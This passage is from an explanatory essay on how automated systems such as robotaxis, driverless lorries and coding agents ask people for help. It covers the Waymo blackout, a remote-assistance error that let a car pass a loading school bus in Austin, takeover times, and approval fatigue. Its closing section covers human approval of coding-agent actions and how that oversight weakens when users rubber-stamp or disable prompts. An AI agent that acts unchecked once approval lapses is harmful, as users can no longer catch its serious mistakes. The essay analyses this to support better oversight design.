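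The order in which staff answer requests may matter as well as their speed. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated soon after the blackout that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays keep growing beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. Some of the cars were blocking others, so answering the one at the front might have freed several behind it. Fleet-DAgger would not account for this, because it is based on the assumption that the robots don't affect one another.

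A smaller version of the problem had already occurred in San Francisco in 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped together in the North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) surveys this and similar incidents and concludes that stopping lowers the immediate risk of a crash but can obstruct traffic and give first responders extra work.

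### A wrong answer in Austin

During the blackout, answers came too late. Three weeks later, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, got a quick but wrong answer, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

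The request itself was a success. The car detected that it needed help, stopped in time and sent a clear question about the one fact that mattered. If it had stayed stopped without sending the question, it would have complied with the law.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the people who assist driverless vehicles, argues that this case casts doubt on the industry's claim that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt seems justified, at least for this kind of advice. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer when it requested help because its own assessment was uncertain.

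The report also raises the questions of whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the pictures, but neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo's assistants without US licences work in the Philippines, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered. The Safety Board has not yet determined the cause.

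A car could treat an answer as evidence instead of as an order. Suppose it is 80% sure that a bus is loading children, and an assistant is right 95% of the time whichever answer is correct. After a "No", the probability that the bus is loading is

$$\frac{0.80\times0.05}{0.80\times0.05+0.20\times0.95}=0.17.$$

A 17% chance of illegally passing a bus full of children is still far too high, so the car should wait or ask a second assistant. If the car's initial estimate had been only 20%, the same answer would have lowered it to about 1%. How much weight to give an answer therefore depends on the machine's initial estimate, how reliable the person is, and what happens if both are wrong.

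### What the companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance worked. None would say how often their vehicles receive help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied only that the frequency varies. Waymo said it keeps detailed records of requests by city and time of day, but considers them a trade secret.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant. The figure is probably out of date, because The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the company was deploying cars to 15 US cities.

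These numbers barely constrain the request rate. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or 3.5 per ride, and the true number could be anywhere below that. Some requests are also unrelated to driving, such as checks on whether a car is clean or empty.

Counting answers would miss many requests, because Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of theirs before an assistant replies, according to the company's letter to Markey. A car that requests help early and keeps working on the problem, like Chernova and Veloso's agent, may need an answer only occasionally. But every unnecessary request still takes a place in the queue until the car withdraws it.

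According to the letter, a car may also request help in an ambiguous situation even if it could confidently proceed. So low confidence is not the only reason for a request, but Waymo has not published the rule its cars use. The blackout and the school bus cases are good evidence of what can go wrong after a machine requests help, but they can't show whether using a margin, a flip test or any other score would have led to better-timed requests.

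Some of the other replies describe ways to keep the burden manageable. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can limit requests by making fewer robotaxis available to passengers. Motional says that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share fell to about 6% after it improved the car's ability to change lanes and steer around things. The company gave only shares, so it is unclear whether the total number of requests fell.

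Cars with better driving software still need context that only people have. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis to correct how they handled closed motorway lanes and junctions where people were directing traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. California had just barred them from its motorways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a police roadblock.

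### Taking over a moving car

A driverless taxi can usually wait for an answer. But in a partly automated car, the person who has to respond is in the driver's seat, and the car may be moving at full speed during the time $L$ in the burden formula.

In their 2017 simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers took to resume control of a self-driving car when asked. The car was travelling at 70 miles an hour, and there was no emergency. Drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and were generally slower if they had been reading. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 60 metres in 2 seconds and 800 metres in 26.

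People respond faster when the situation is urgent. In the earlier studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, drivers took about 3 seconds on average to respond. But a driver who takes the wheel quickly may still make a poor decision because they don't yet understand the traffic.

The range matters more to a designer than the average, because a request that gives 5 seconds' warning leaves the slowest drivers unprepared. A trigger based on the current margin may give even less. If the margin becomes small only when a car travelling at 70 miles an hour is 40 metres from an obstacle, the driver has 1.3 seconds left. The version of SafeDAgger that predicted its errors one second ahead would have been too late for most of these drivers.

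The trigger therefore has to predict trouble well in advance, or the vehicle has to stay safe until someone responds. Aurora takes the second approach and designs its lorries to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if no assistant answers. A slow answer then delays the lorry instead of causing a crash, as long as there is somewhere safe to stop.

### Too few requests and too many

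People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. In an experiment in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half-hour. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The person employed to watch the road had been looking at a phone until about a second before the impact.

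Assistants who only answer requests, as Waymo's do, avoid part of this problem. They still have to be alert when a request arrives, and the companies use very different schedules to achieve that. May Mobility gives its assistants a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, in shifts of less than 8 hours. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with a lunch break and other rests. Neither company published error rates with these rules, so it is impossible to tell which schedule works better.

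People may do better with a moderate number of requests than with very few. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators who helped automated vehicles through road works, found that operators could handle several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. But these operators were fresh and alert, and higher satisfaction doesn't imply higher accuracy, so the result is weak evidence of how well people would perform in the tenth hour of a shift.

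When requests are frequent, people may start to approve them out of habit. Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests.

That figure is compatible with careless approval, but doesn't prove it. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions and 5 of them are harmful. A user who checks every proposal approves 95, and one who never reads them approves 100. The approval rates are close, but only the first user stops the harmful actions. To tell the two users apart, an engineer would have to measure how often people approve proposals known to be bad, for example by adding a few fake ones that do nothing if approved.

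If frequent requests do make people careless, asking more often can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 decisions and asks the operator about the 50 hardest. The operator gets 2% of those wrong, which is 1 mistake. The robot decides the next 250 hardest cases alone and gets 8% of them wrong, which is 20 more. If the designer then raises the threshold so that the robot asks about all 300, the operator starts to skim and gets 10% wrong, which is 30 mistakes instead of 21. Five of them are among the 50 hardest cases, where the operator used to make one.

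Each request looks worthwhile by itself, but together they make the operator worse at answering all of them. Chow's rule doesn't account for this effect if the designer treats the operator's error rate as fixed. A designer who measures the operator's accuracy at a low request rate and then raises the threshold should measure it again.

People can also respond to too many requests by switching them off. In Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code, new users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Many of the experienced users may have had good reason to trust it by then, and they also interrupted it more often than new users did. But once users have turned off the approval step, they can stop an agent from making a serious mistake only if they happen to notice that it is about to make one.
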